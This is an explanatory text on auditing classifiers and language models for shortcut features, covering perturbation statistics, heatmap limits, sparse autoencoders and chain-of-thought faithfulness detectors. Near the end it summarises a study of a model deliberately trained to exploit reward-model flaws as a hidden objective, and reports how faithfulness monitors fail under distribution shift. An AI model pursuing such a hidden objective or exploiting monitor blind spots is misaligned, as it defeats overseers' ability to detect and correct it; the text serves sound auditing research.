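For the cow classifier, an auditor could cut 200 correctly classified cows out of their grassy photographs and paste them onto sand. Suppose that 120 predictions change. The rate is 60%, and its 95% margin is

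$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{200}}\approx 0.07$$

or 7 percentage points either way. If no prediction had changed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Pasting also leaves unnatural edges, which could have changed some of the predictions, so the auditor should paste the same cows onto other photographs of grass. If that changes 30 predictions, or 15%, then moving from grass to sand accounts for about 45 of the 60 points. The margin on this difference is about 8 points, treating the two rates as independent.

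Some features are harder to edit, such as an animal's pose. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) used a network that generates images to make such edits. Small changes to its early layers alter large things, like the shape of a building, while changes to its late layers alter fine texture. They searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier give a particular wrong answer. Five people then voted on whether the picture still showed the original object, because if it didn't, the classifier's new answer might not be a mistake.

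In each experiment, people checked about 192 generated images before any change and rejected about 53 because the images didn't show what they were supposed to. Without this check, an auditor could easily blame the classifier for errors caused by bad images.

The results also show why testing one feature isn't enough. The table gives the average size of the change needed to fool two versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. A higher number means a more robust network.

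| Part of the image changed | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Large shapes (first six layers) | 89 | 33 |
| Fine detail (last six layers) | 7.4 | 141 |

The special training made the network far harder to fool with fine detail but easier to fool with large shapes. An auditor who tested only texture would have wrongly concluded that the network had become harder to fool overall. The search also often changes several things at once. To get the classifier to label a volcano "goldfish", it darkened the sky, added lava and put rocks in the foreground. The result shows that the classifier is fragile, but not which feature was responsible.

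### How many images the groups need

A network may change its answer when a cow's background switches from grass to sand, yet still classify most real photographs of cows on sand correctly, because they contain other cues. To find out whether relying on the background does harm, the auditor measures accuracy separately for each group of images, such as cows on sand. This usually takes more images than people expect.

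In the cow example, 2.5% of the photographs show cows on sand, so a random test set of 1,000 contains about 25 of them. If the network gets 15 right, its accuracy in that group is 60%, with a margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{25}}\approx 0.19$$

The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 79%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way takes about 370 photographs of cows on sand. A random sample would need nearly 15,000 photographs to include that many, so searching specifically for cows on sand takes much less work.

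Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several uncertain estimates. If the true accuracy were 60% in each of four groups with 25 images, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 50% on average. A team could spend weeks working on a group that is no worse than the others. Retesting the suspected group on new images avoids this.

Delzer and Bender used small datasets because medical teams often have little data. For most tasks, they used 800 training images and 200 validation images. A group that makes up 1% of the data then has two validation images, so its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

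Suppose a team uses two such images to choose between a network that is right 60% of the time in that group and one that is right 90% of the time. The worse network will match or beat the better one about 45% of the time. Delzer and Bender conclude that choosing models and settings this way is unreliable because there are too few examples from small groups. The same problem also affects repairs. After an audit has identified the shortcut, the team can retrain the last layer on balanced data, but it can't tell from two images whether the repair worked.

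### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

An audit can also fail at the first step, if the search for candidate features misses the one the network uses. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by building shortcuts into the training data. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, one class came with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then tried three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, tests for concepts that a person has named, and lists of the training images that most influenced an answer.

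When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, heatmaps highlighted the tag, but they also did so for networks that didn't use it. The table shows how closely the heatmaps for tagged hand X-rays matched an ideal map with all the relevance on the tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Type of heatmap | Network uses the tag | Network doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
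| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

For dog breeds, the gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more when the network didn't use the tag (0.76) than when it did (0.71). A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses the tag, but it is a reason to remove the tag and check whether the predictions change.

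An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at an image that has one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps from normal and faulty networks on clean X-rays, and concluded that the maps gave no useful warning. Their results complicate that conclusion somewhat, because for three of the four methods the maps from the two networks did differ, with only weak similarity (0.35 to 0.39 on the hand X-rays). But a map of a clean X-ray can't highlight a tag that isn't there, and an auditor normally has no faultless copy of the network for comparison.

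The blurred background was harder still to detect, and the researchers had trouble finding it with either heatmaps or concept tests, even when they knew what they were looking for. Blur has no obvious outline, and a heatmap that highlights part of the background doesn't show whether the network responded to the objects there or to their sharpness.

The paper also includes an experiment in which 200 people rated, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The table shows the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a spurious signal, so lower ratings are better.

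| What people saw | Not warned about spurious signals | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat less confident in the faulty classifier, but people rejected it only if they had received a warning and seen the concept tests. A concept test measures the network's response to a concept that someone has chosen, so it makes sense that the tests helped most when people already had an idea of the problem.

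*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. It too studies explanations from networks with and without a spurious signal, using a measure that can compare different kinds of explanation. Both papers can be right, because a statistical comparison may detect differences that a person looking at heatmaps would miss.

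SpRAy was meant to help with this problem, since it doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut first. It found the aeroplane padding, but Delzer and Bender report that it struggles when the feature is complex or the groups are very unequal. These are the conditions in which an auditor most needs help. In CelebA's blond-hair task, for example, the shortcut is gender. A face contains many small cues to gender, such as a beard, make-up or the shape of the chin, so the maps didn't fall into clear groups as they do for a tag in a corner. Rare groups also give the method few maps to cluster.

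As an alternative, Delzer and Bender examine counterfactual explanations, which are images altered just enough to change the network's answer. If the network decides whether people are smiling, a sensible counterfactual changes the mouth. In one of their examples, the mouth stayed the same and a watermark in the corner became darker, which revealed that the network was using the watermark. Of the repair methods they compared, counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistently effective. In this method, an expert labels the counterfactual images, and the network is trained on those it misclassified. The auditor doesn't have to guess the shortcut beforehand, but someone still has to look at the altered images and recognise that a watermark has nothing to do with smiling.

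### Removing features from language models

Text has no background to cut out, so audits of language models often work with internal features instead. A single neuron in these models tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers $h$ as a sum of a few simpler parts:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

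Each direction $d_i$ stands for one feature, and $a_i$ is how active that feature is. For any given text, nearly all the $a_i$ are zero. An auditor can read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents. To test whether the model uses the feature, the auditor can then subtract $a_i d_i$ and see how the output changes.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) audited the features used by a classifier. They trained it on a language model's internal activations to tell nurses from professors by their biographies. In the training data, every nurse was a woman and every professor a man, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well. The researchers found the features that most affected the classifier, judged which ones were about gender, and removed them. On balanced data, accuracy in predicting the profession rose from about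 62% to 88%, and further training raised it to 93%.

The training data could not have shown which rule was right, as when every cow in a dataset stands on grass. A person supplied the missing information by reading the features, without collecting any biographies of male nurses. This was easier because gender is easy to recognise in text. An auditor might miss a shortcut that depends on sentence length or the style of a particular website.

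Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried a harder case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and questioning the model. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

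The experiment is good evidence that access to a model's internals and training data helps auditors. It doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. The teams also knew there was something to find, much like the people Adebayo and colleagues had warned, whereas most developers who audit a new model don't.

### Audit tools under distribution shift

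Audits often use classifiers, which can also learn shortcuts. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect chest tubes from a network's features. If most of the patients with tubes were lying down for their X-rays, the probe may have learned to detect posture. It would do well on a test set with the same correlation and fail at a hospital where everyone lies down. The auditor might report that the network represents chest tubes when it only represents posture.

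*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure in detectors meant to tell whether a language model's chain of thought reflects how the model really reached its answer. The study covers nearly 15,000 chains of thought from eight models. Every existing detector's AUROC fell by at least 0.15 when it was applied to a different subject, model or language. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48 on other languages, which is no better than guessing.

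The researchers also tested whether a detector gives the same verdict after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase. Before the experiment, they committed to the prediction that distribution shift would cause many of the disagreements. The prediction was wrong, because over 80% of the instability came from random seeds, and the same detector often gave different verdicts under different seeds even without a shift. Their new method, which trains the detector to ignore irrelevant changes, scored 0.72 on their measure of reliability, compared with 0.67 for the best single detector and 0.71 for four seeds of an ordinary detector combined. The new method also gave no verdict on 51% of the texts.

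An auditor should repeat an analysis with several seeds before blaming a change in the data. Averaging the results is an easy way to make verdicts more consistent, but it doesn't necessarily make them correct. For example, four detectors can agree on an input in an unfamiliar language even when none of them is reliable in that language.

Mohammad and colleagues also prove a limit on detectors that observe only how a model's answers respond to changes in its written reasoning. If two models respond identically, no such detector can distinguish one that uses the reasoning from one that doesn't. METR's request for deep access to a developer's systems reflects a similar concern. Access to the internals avoids this limit, but detectors still lose accuracy on new models. Training a detector on three or four models instead of one raised its AUROC on other models only to 0.65, so an auditor needs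 some labelled examples from the model being audited.
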